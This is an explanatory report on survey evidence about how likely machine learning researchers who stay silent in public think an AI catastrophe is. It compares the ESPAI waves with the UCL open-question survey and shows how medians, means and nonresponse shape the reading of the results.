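# What machine learning researchers who stay silent on AI catastrophe believe: the survey evidence

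## Who the silent researchers are and how surveys try to reach them

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence think it could cause human extinction, or a loss of human power about as severe and permanent. This report calls either outcome an AI catastrophe. Others in the field regard the idea as science fiction. People on both sides write essays, sign open letters and give interviews, and most of what outsiders know about expert opinion comes from them. But these outspoken people are a small part of the field. About 21,800 people published papers at just six leading venues in 2022, and most of them have never said anything in public about AI catastrophe.

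Researchers who speak publicly about AI catastrophe are self-selected. Those who fear extinction have a reason to write about it, as do those who are annoyed by that fear, but those who have barely thought about the subject do not. The balance of opinion in the published debate could therefore be very different from the balance in the field. AI Impacts wrote in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that from voiced opinion alone it is hard to tell "a loud minority" from "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". Müller and Bostrom had earlier seen that some people were concerned and others indifferent, and they ran a poll in 2012 and 2013 to find out how opinion was distributed (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

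A self-selected group can differ widely from a broad sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event on the subject before it began. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment fell in the 40 to 60 percent band, while AI researchers answering a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the audience came from a different population, chose among bands instead of typing a number, read a slightly altered question, and answered more than two years later. Still, the audience was not a representative sample of the field, and neither are the signatories of an open letter, who are self-selected in much the same way.

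Here, a silent researcher is someone who publishes machine learning research and has taken no public position on AI catastrophe, though they may speak out on other issues, such as biased algorithms or lost jobs. No survey samples silent researchers directly. Doing so would require searching the public record of every author on a survey's list and removing those who had taken a position. Survey teams instead write to authors in general, most of whom are silent, so every conclusion about silent researchers is inferred from a group that also includes people who have taken a position.

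The 2023 survey mixes outspoken researchers with silent ones, but this probably has little effect on the median answer. Only 10.3 percent of respondents chose the top answer on how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which described the topic as a particular interest of theirs. Thinking about a subject is different from speaking about it, but few people campaign on a subject that doesn't particularly interest them. Suppose one respondent in ten had spoken publicly and, in the extreme case, that those people gave the highest answers of all. Without them, the median would fall only to what had been the 45th percentile. The average would move further, because a few very high answers can raise it a lot. The larger gap is between the researchers who answered the survey and the much greater number who did not.

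### How the main survey works

The best-known attempt to reach the whole field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace led the survey, which AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Machine learning is unusual in that researchers publish mostly at peer-reviewed conferences, so the survey relies on the author lists of big conferences as a fair record of who is active. These lists omit people who publish only at lesser venues, and a first-year doctoral student with one co-authored paper counts the same as a laboratory head.

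For the 2016 wave, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) set out to survey everyone who had published in 2015 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS) or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 responded. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes and came with a financial reward, and the invitation did not mention its content or goals. The respondents came from 43 countries. Most worked in universities, and their median career length was six years, so they were mostly not the well-known names of the public debate.

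The 2022 wave surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organisers split these researchers at random with another survey team and wrote to everyone in their share whose address they could find, about 4,271 people. They received 738 responses, some partial. The published welcome page described a study of progress in artificial intelligence that would take around 15 minutes, and asked people for their best guesses.

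A much larger survey followed in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) first reported it in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version under the same title in October 2025. The survey added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to the original two venues. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of the roughly 21,800 people who published in the six venues in 2022. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed and 18,459 worked. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, or 15 percent of those with working addresses.

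For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers put the address list in random order, then offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, with a charitable donation as an alternative. They announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. Most recipients got their invitation on October 15 and had until October 24 to respond. The median respondent spent about 16 minutes on the survey.

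The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The organisers kept it vague to make it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views on risk. But the emails linked to earlier ESPAI surveys and included some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so recipients who followed the links or already knew AI Impacts could guess that risk would come up.

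To keep the questionnaire short, the organisers sent most questions to a random subset of respondents, between 5 and 50 percent of them, so nobody saw every question. Some readers of the results have been misled because a given question can have 655 answers in a survey of 2,778 people. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method that the other respondents didn't skip that question but were given a different one.

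Random assignment also lets the organisers test their wording. On several topics they wrote two or three versions of a question and gave each to a different random group. Large groups drawn at random from the same respondents should hold similar views on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance allows, the wording is the likely cause. For forecasts of AI milestones, for example, the organisers gave half the respondents a probability and asked by what year the milestone would be that likely. They gave the other half a year and asked how likely the milestone was by then. Each person got the same format throughout, to limit confusion.

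### The questions about catastrophe

Two kinds of ESPAI question bear on AI catastrophe. They differ in ways that are easy to lose in a headline.

One kind of question depends on what AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI: machines that can, without help, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. They then assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and divided 100 percent among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity. These ran from "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The three in between were "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

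This five-outcome question has appeared in every published wave, and in 2023 every respondent received it. It was the only question that nobody could skip. It has two limitations. Extinction is only an example of an extremely bad outcome, so a respondent may have been thinking of something less final, such as a lasting worldwide dictatorship. The answer is also conditional on HLMI arriving. Someone who gives "extremely bad" 5 percent if HLMI arrives, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it ever will, implies a 4 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04). The two figures could be far apart for a respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever exist.

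The other kind asks about catastrophe outright. AI Impacts introduced two such questions in 2022, for a subset of respondents, and added another in 2023, when each respondent was assigned one of the three:

- The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It set no time limit, and 1,321 people answered it in 2023.
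- The loss-of-control version asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome. In 2023, 661 people answered it.
- The hundred-year version repeated the general one but added "within the next 100 years". It was new in 2023, and 655 people answered it.

These three questions match the definition of AI catastrophe closely, and none requires the respondent to assume that HLMI will exist. A consistent person would never give the loss-of-control version or the hundred-year version a higher probability than the general one, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe (deliberate misuse is another) and the next hundred years are only part of the future. But no respondent saw more than one of the three, so the data allow comparisons only between groups and can't show whether any individual was consistent.

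Respondents typed their own number instead of picking from a list. The team discarded only two answers to the extinction questions in 2023, both because they were outside 0 to 100.

### What a median can hide

Reports of these surveys usually quote the median, the mean, or the share of respondents who gave 10 percent or more. Suppose five researchers answer the general extinction question with 0, 0, 5, 10 and 60 percent.

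The median respondent is the person in the middle when the answers are sorted, here the one who said 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, 75 ÷ 5, or 15 percent. Two of the five people, or 40 percent, gave an answer of 10 percent or more. So "researchers say 5 percent", "researchers say 15 percent" and "two in five researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance" all describe the same five answers.

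The mean, the median and the share respond differently to changes in the answers. If the most worried researcher changes their answer from 60 to 95 percent, the mean rises to 22 percent while the median and the share do not change. If all five had instead answered 5 percent, the mean and median would both be 5 percent and the share would be zero. A median of 5 percent can therefore come from a field that broadly agrees on a small risk, or from a field split between people who see no risk and people who see a great deal.

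The share of people who answer "10 percent or more" can be much larger than the share who answer "more than 10 percent", because many people choose round numbers and answer exactly 10. In the toy group, two in five gave at least 10 percent, but only one in five gave more than 10. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same 2023 results in different parts of their paper. The chart in the preprint counts answers of 10 percent or higher, which is the safer reading.

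Survey researchers distinguish unit nonresponse, when an invited person does not take the survey at all, from item nonresponse, when a person takes it but skips a question or leaves before reaching it. In the 2023 wave, almost all the missing answers came from unit nonresponse, since about 85 percent of people with working addresses never answered a question, while 95 percent of those who started reached the end. Nonresponse bias is the error that results when people who do not answer hold different views from those who do. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording, order or answer format of questions about the same thing. A non-attitude is an answer that someone makes up on the spot, having had no opinion before being asked.

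### The other surveys

There are fewer surveys like ESPAI than one might expect. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences as ESPAI's 2016 survey. They reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts warns against comparing much of their data directly with its own. In 2022 Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It asked whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such a catastrophe would not necessarily mean extinction, since a nuclear war might leave many survivors. In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked computer science professors how optimistic they were about where AI would end up. The table's figures for these three surveys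 come from Grace and colleagues, who review them alongside their own.

| Survey | Year fielded | Group invited | Number answering | Response rate | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors of 2015 | 352 | 21% | Probabilities for five outcomes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2018 | 524 | 20% | Probabilities for five outcomes, with HLMI defined differently |
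| ESPAI | 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2021 | 738 | 17% | Probabilities for five outcomes; for some, one of two extinction questions |
| NLP Community Metasurvey | 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 | 5% of the target population | Agree or disagree with one statement |
| Generation Lab | 2023 | Computer science professors | 216 | – | Degree of optimism or pessimism |
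| ESPAI | 2023 | Authors of 2022 at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | Probabilities for five outcomes; one of three extinction questions |

The dash marks a rate that Grace and colleagues do not report. The table leaves out a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues held in 2022. Its participants were experienced forecasters and 59 subject experts, who came from nuclear and biological risk as well as AI, so it is a poor guide to what the typical machine learning author believes. A newer survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), had about 50 percent more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI, but a response rate of 4 percent, according to AI Impacts.

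Arguments about what the field believes rely mostly on the 2023 wave. Grace's account of the method lists the results of the 2024 wave as still to come. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 language models with a human benchmark, the 1,321 people who had answered the general extinction question in October 2023. The human answers were by then three years old, which is a long time in this field.

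### Three readings of silence

If a researcher has published for a decade and never mentioned AI catastrophe, there are at least three ways to interpret the silence.

Silent researchers may dismiss the risk, just as most physicists publish nothing against perpetual motion machines because they see nothing to discuss. If so, the people who write about catastrophe would be unusual mainly in taking it seriously, and everyone else, when surveyed, should give probabilities near zero or treat the subject as a distraction from real problems.

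Or the researcher may be privately concerned and think catastrophe likely enough to act on. They may stay silent because speaking could lose them a grant or a promotion, or embarrass their employer. They may also wrongly assume that colleagues would scoff, or feel that the topic belongs to someone else's specialty. An anonymous questionnaire should reveal this concern, which is a large part of the reason for running one.

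Finally, some silent researchers may have no settled opinion. Someone who works on making image classifiers faster may never have had reason to form a view on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. They can still enter a number in a survey, particularly if they are paid $50 to complete it, but they might have given a quite different number on another day or if the question had been worded differently.

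All three kinds of researcher surely exist among some 20,000 authors, and the dispute is over their proportions. One person types "5" to mean "practically never", without considering that 5 percent is one chance in twenty. Another types it after real thought and finds it alarming, and a third picks it because it sounds suitably small. These answers are identical in the published data, so telling them apart takes other evidence: who chose to answer, whether the number changes with the question's wording, what else the same people say about the risk, and whether they talk differently when nobody is quoting them.

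## The case that many silent researchers take the risk seriously

The main defenders of this view are Katja Grace and her co-authors on ESPAI. They argue that the typical machine learning author, given an anonymous questionnaire, declines to rule out a catastrophe. They do not argue that the typical author expects one, or that 5 percent is the correct probability. When the 2023 results came out, Grace told *New Scientist* that "most AI researchers don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity". She thought this belief was "much more telling than the exact percentage risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*.

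In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace says she is arguing against the assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about it destroying humanity. If that were true, the public would have good reason to relax. A survey can refute the assumption even if its respondents are poor forecasters, because it only has to show what they believe.

Most researchers on the survey's lists are silent, and the outspoken ones seem too few to have produced the results by themselves. So if most respondents give catastrophe a real probability, many silent researchers must too, at least among those who answer surveys.

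### Results by wave

The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" on the five-outcome question was 5 percent in all three published waves. Medians for the explicit questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment were 5 or 10 percent. The table combines figures from the preprint and the journal article by Grace and colleagues. A dash marks a figure that appears in neither.

| Question | Year fielded | Number answering | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
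|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", if HLMI exists | 2016 | – | 5% | – | – |
| "Extremely bad", if HLMI exists | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| "Extremely bad", if HLMI exists | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
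| The same, from loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Every median is at least 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in 2023 gave at least 10 percent, depending on the question. AI Impacts argues that the median respondent on all three explicit questions puts the overall risk at 5 percent or more, since answers to the two narrower questions can only understate it.

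When the organisers asked explicitly about extinction or disempowerment, the answers were no lower than the probabilities people gave for "extremely bad" outcomes. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), Grace guessed from this that much of the "extremely bad" probability refers to disasters on that scale rather than lesser ones.

In 2023, though, the explicit answers about extinction were higher than they should have been. The general question about extinction had a mean of 16.2 percent, compared with 9 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because extremely bad outcomes include extinction, and assuming that HLMI exists should, if anything, raise the estimate. Part of the gap may come from the answer format, since respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes in the second question, which left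 less for each.

The median has also changed less than the answers have. A large group of respondents seems to answer exactly 5 percent, so the median can stay at 5 while answers on either side move. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10 percent, and a rise of two or three points in that share would have doubled the median. By 2023 the share had fallen to 38 percent. It is hard to say whether concern dropped, because the means on the two explicit questions asked in both years barely moved, and only about 150 people answered each of them in 2022.

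Grace and colleagues report that the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which defined HLMI differently, got a lower median, 2 percent, for the "extremely bad" outcome.

### How the answers spread out

The field behind the 5 percent median is divided. On the five-outcome question in 2023, about 42 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" less than 5 percent. Another 20 percent gave it between 5 and just under 10, 28 percent gave it between 10 and just under 25, and 10 percent gave it 25 or more. (These bands follow from the shares that Grace and colleagues report at each of the three cut-off points.)

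The papers do not report how many people gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of exactly zero. It was at most 36 percent, because 64 percent gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome.

The explicit questions allow a tighter estimate. For each one, the preprint gives the interquartile range, the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. The range on the general question was 19 points, and since people favour round numbers, those two answers were almost certainly 1 and 20 percent. The range of 29 on the loss-of-control question suggests 1 and 30, and the range of 19.9 on the hundred-year question suggests 0.1 and 20. If these guesses are right, no more than a quarter of respondents answered zero on each question, and about three quarters answered 1 percent or more on the general question.

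The quarter of respondents who gave the highest answers to the general question must have averaged at least about 39 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent and the quartiles were 1, 5 and 20 percent, so the lower three quarters of respondents can have contributed at most 6.5 points to the mean. If the whole field would answer as the respondents did, which is a disputed assumption, about 5,400 of the 21,800 authors would put the risk at 20 percent or higher. Few of them can have said so in public, given how small the outspoken group is.

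AI Impacts compared every answer from the first two waves and found that the share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 50 percent chance rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. The increase does not seem to have lasted, since in 2023 only one respondent in ten gave such an outcome even a 25 percent chance.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues against reading an answer of 5 as "practically never", because someone whose real guess was one in a million, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. If 5 did mean almost nothing, it would also be unclear what 10 or 50 meant. Answers to the hundred-year question give Grace's argument some support. The 25th percentile was 0.1, so at least some respondents typed a decimal when they wanted a very small number. This doesn't show how much thought respondents gave to an answer of 5.

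### Most of the worried are optimists

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents were net optimists, meaning they thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48 percent still gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5 percent chance. Multiplying the two shares gives about 33 percent of all respondents. Since 58 percent of all respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance, more than half of the people who saw such a risk were net optimists.

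Likewise, 59 percent of net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. In 2022, according to AI Impacts, respondents on average gave a 24 percent chance to extremely good outcomes, 26 to on balance good, 18 to more or less neutral, 17 to on balance bad and 14 to extremely bad. That puts half the probability on good outcomes and 31 percent on bad ones. The median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022 and 2023.

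These mixed views suggest one way a researcher could take the risk seriously and never mention it. Someone who thinks AI will probably be good for humanity, with perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, has no obvious side in a debate between people who expect doom and people who find the idea absurd, and might sign neither side's letters. This explanation does not assume that researchers are afraid to speak, but it is only a plausible one, because ESPAI did not ask respondents why they had spoken or stayed silent.

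### Agreement across the field

If the high estimates came from only one part of machine learning, they would be weak evidence about silent researchers elsewhere. Grace and colleagues checked for this in the 2023 data and found only modest differences between groups. The median answer to the explicit questions was 5 percent in both universities and industry. It was 5 percent among people who had graduated in North America or Europe, and 10 percent among those who had graduated in Asia. Respondents from the four venues the organisers added in 2023 held similar opinions to those from the original two.

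Seniority mattered slightly more. The paper gives the share of each group that put at least 5 percent on extremely bad outcomes:

| Group (2023 wave) | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 58% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |
| Began a PhD by 2003 | 55% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51% |
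| At least 20 years in current field | 48% |

Heavily cited researchers answered much like everyone else, which counts against the idea that students and newcomers account for the result. But the share answering 5 percent or more declines with years in the field. It is under half among people with twenty years or more, so that group's median must be below 5 percent. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which is fair for a drop of ten points, particularly as they do not report group sizes and some of the difference could be chance. Still, if the silent researchers of interest are the long-established ones, they may be a little more sceptical than respondents overall.

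### People who had barely thought about it

The result most relevant to silent researchers comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. ESPAI asked people how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five possible answers, each with an example, were "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this"), "a little" ("It has come up in conversation a few times"), "a moderate amount" (reading something about it now and again), "a lot" (having thought enough to have their own views) and "a great deal" (having a particular interest).

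AI Impacts looked separately at the people who had chosen one of the two lowest answers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with the different versions of the question combined, was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample.

Grace uses this result to answer the objection that worried people were more likely to take the survey and so inflated its numbers. A person who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines is unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because of a strong fear of them. Such a person also probably knew nothing of AI Impacts or its earlier surveys, and so could not easily have guessed what this one would ask. Concerned volunteers may well have been over-represented, but they don't explain the median of 5 percent, which is the same without them.

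The same respondents are also the closest the data comes to a sample of silent researchers. Hardly anyone takes a public position on a subject that has only come up in conversation a few times, so almost all of them should be silent. Grace and colleagues count 621 of them, about 23 percent of those who answered the five-outcome question. They do not represent every kind of silent researcher, since someone who has thought hard about catastrophe and kept quiet would be in a different group, but they probably resemble a large part of the field.

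The outspoken minority could not account for the median. Fifty-eight percent of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5 percent, so the median would fall below 5 percent only if the most worried 16 percent of respondents were removed.

Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9 percent on the extinction questions, somewhat higher than the low-thought group. If the low-thought group's answers were naive, one might expect the people who had thought more to give lower numbers. Grace and colleagues are careful about the cause, because thinking about a danger may make people more concerned, but people who are already concerned also have more reason to think about it. The paper also reports that 71 percent of the high-thought group gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of more than 10 percent, but another table gives that group a median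 of 5 percent for the same outcome. Both figures cannot be right, so the 71 percent is best not used.

The subgroup result guards the median against only one kind of bias. It can't show what nonrespondents think, and people who find the subject silly might have ignored the invitation whether or not they had thought much about it. People who have thought little about a subject are less likely to have joined the survey because of it, but they are also more likely to have made up a number when asked, which makes it harder to call their answers beliefs.

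### Evidence since 2023

On 31 October 2025, Grace wrote on the AI Impacts blog that the results of the 2024 ESPAI wave were "coming soon". That post was still the blog's latest in January 2026, and AI Impacts does not appear to have published the results since.

The delay matters because researchers' expectations in 2023 already look dated. The combined forecast in Grace and colleagues' preprint was that it would take another 19 years for AI to have a 50 percent chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A researcher who answered 5 percent when that seemed two decades away might well give a different answer today.

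The signatories see "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They do not call for a pause, and they give no probability of catastrophe. Having signed, they are no longer silent, and some may have spoken publicly before. Others may have held the concern privately for years, as Grace's case would predict, but a list of signatures does not show when people formed their views or how many of their colleagues declined to sign.

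A survey would be better evidence. Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November 2026, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. He wrote that unease about the pace has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The survey's own publication is hard to trace, and without it readers cannot check who paid for the survey, how the organisers chose their sample, what share of people replied, how they worded the question, or whether they asked for a probability of catastrophe.

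The nearest comparison in ESPAI is a 2023 question from Grace and colleagues about which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35 percent chose "somewhat slower" or "much slower", 27 percent chose the current speed, and 38 percent chose a faster one. A move from 35 percent to more than half would be a large change in three years, but these two results can't establish that it happened. ESPAI's answer options did not include stopping, and its question was about AI progress in general, while Sandle's report concerns the frontier. The two groups of respondents may also have been quite different. A researcher can also want AI to slow down because of lost jobs or misinformation while thinking extinction very unlikely. Until the details of the newer survey are available, its result is only a hint that researchers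 have become more worried.

### A belief in the risk, not a forecast of it

Grace and her co-authors acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and think few of them can be close to the truth because they disagree so widely. Averages of many noisy guesses are sometimes accurate, but nobody knows whether these are. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace recommends treating the results as rough estimates that call for urgent, more dedicated study, and she advises against acting on the exact figures. She still thinks the guesses are worth collecting. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully already relies on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

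It is also unclear which catastrophe respondents have in mind, because the explicit questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace notes that some written comments mentioned dangers other than extinction, and that in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about those. Headlines that mention only extinction, such as the Washington Examiner's, are therefore more specific than the data justify. AI Impacts warns against another mistake, reading a median of 5 percent as "5 percent of researchers expect disaster".

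Grace does not define "strongly implausible", so the number of researchers her claim covers depends on the threshold chosen. If giving catastrophe a 1 percent chance counts as considering it possible, about three quarters of the people who answered the general question in 2023 qualify. At a threshold of 5 percent, at least half of respondents qualify on every version of the question. At 10 percent, a majority qualifies only on the loss-of-control version, at 51 percent.

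## The case that most silent researchers give the risk little weight

A researcher can regard AI catastrophe as possible and still hardly ever think about it. Someone who answers 5 percent to a survey question about extinction may not think about the subject again for years. On this reading, silent researchers don't write about catastrophe because other things concern them, and asking them about extinction in a survey makes the subject look more important to them than it is.

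Few people write publicly about something that doesn't occupy them, so we should expect researchers who give the risk little weight to stay silent, even if they think it is above zero and aren't afraid to speak. A survey can test this explanation by asking researchers an open question about what worries them about AI. If the explanation is right, few of them should mention extinction unprompted.

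Some researchers also think talk of extinction does harm. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reported that many AI researchers and ethicists who had spoken to the journal were frustrated by such talk. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete over AI, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that talk of extinction lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the unknowns multiply so fast as forecasts reach further ahead that planning around them becomes impractical. A researcher who accepted these arguments would have a reason to stay out of the extinction debate, since even a sceptical contribution keeps it going.

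*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) disputed the editorial's priorities and counted the journal among critics who want to push the question of extinction aside or into the distant future. The editorial's complaint is still current. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies had made the situation worse. But Marcus is an outspoken critic, and the people who talked to Nature were not a sample of the field, so neither source shows how common this attitude is among silent researchers.

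### What researchers name when nobody suggests an answer

In the summer of 2024, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked a large group of AI researchers an open question about their worries. The team's first publication, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), covered values, training data and the role of the public. A later paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), focused on risk.

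The UCL team invited 99,516 people. About 7.6 percent started the questionnaire, and the team analysed the answers of 4,260, or 4.3 percent of those invited. AI Impacts, which gives the rate as 4 percent, describes the recruiting methods as similar to ESPAI's. But ESPAI's organisers took their list from six named venues, while the UCL team selected its own population. The UCL respondents came from more than 90 countries, and more than three quarters worked in universities.

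The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 respondents answered it in their own words. To turn the answers into percentages, the team coded them by reading each one and labelling its topic. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of this work over a summer. The team first tried automated methods, then settled on repeated rounds of coding by hand because these captured more of the range of issues. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

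The table gives the twelve most common labels and four less common ones that relate to catastrophe.

| Worry (UCL survey, summer 2024) | Share of answers | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | People using AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
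| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | Changes to relationships, norms and social structures |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair results from AI systems |
| Privacy | 4.0% | Exposure or exploitation of private information |
| Performance | 4.0% | Errors and limited reliability |
| Regulation | 4.0% | Too little, too much or poor regulation |
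| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

Existential risk came sixteenth on the full list of concerns, behind hype. About 126 people named it. Nearly a quarter of respondents mentioned use or misuse. One of them dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence and worried instead about what people do with AI that is far more "stupid". Only 1.4 percent of respondents wrote that nothing worried them.

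Karanam writes that the headline figure of 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. The shares on the full list add up to about 137 percent, so some answers must have received more than one label, and adding the labels together would count some people twice. Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment together therefore cover between 4.0 and 8.4 percent of respondents. Including the vaguer labels "advanced AI" and "safety" raises the maximum to 12 percent, so at least 88 percent of respondents named only other things.

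The labels also group worries by cause, not severity. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pandemic would presumably be classed under malicious use, although ESPAI's general question about extinction covers such an attack if it is severe enough. Karanam found that few people who mentioned misuse described a particular case, so it is impossible to tell how many had something that extreme in mind.

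Even researchers who expect very capable AI rarely name existential risk as their worry. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, leaving respondents to define the term, and 51 percent agreed while 24 percent disagreed. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. This is some of the best evidence that most silent researchers give the risk little weight, because it comes from researchers who already accept the premise that worries people most.

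### The case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because, they write, surveys asking for the date of a technological threshold or the probability of a catastrophe "mask the uncertainty and diversity that normally characterises scientific research". They would also prefer researchers and policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. Karanam adds that expert opinion is valuable here for what it reveals about the concerns of people close to the technology, not for its power to predict.

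The complaint that medians mask the spread of answers is fair to headlines that report a single median, but less fair to Grace and colleagues, whose papers show how widely the answers vary. But even a full set of probabilities can't show how a researcher ranks catastrophe among other concerns, because ESPAI's extinction questions focus on one danger at a time.

The UCL team reused questions from British opinion surveys to compare researchers with the public. Researchers were more positive about AI's benefits, but the two groups largely agreed about which risks mattered, although the team had expected their views to differ markedly. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* gives the researchers' main concerns from a list of possible negative effects: misinformation and fake news (77 percent), use of personal data without consent (65 percent), cybercrime (59 percent)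 and less social interaction (47 percent). Overall, 54 percent of researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater.

Researchers were less insistent than the British public that AI systems should explain their decisions, but stricter about training data. Forty-seven percent of university researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission before training on anyone's text or images, compared with 43 percent of industry researchers and 37 percent of the public. A quarter of the public answered "don't know", which accounts for part of the gap. Nationality may also explain some of the differences, because the researchers came from around the world.

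O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers are more "normal" than the public debate suggests. If researchers were privately preoccupied with a danger that outsiders don't see, their list of worries should differ from other people's, but the two are similar. Researchers are still not complacent. Four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent agreed.

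### Two researchers who objected to ESPAI

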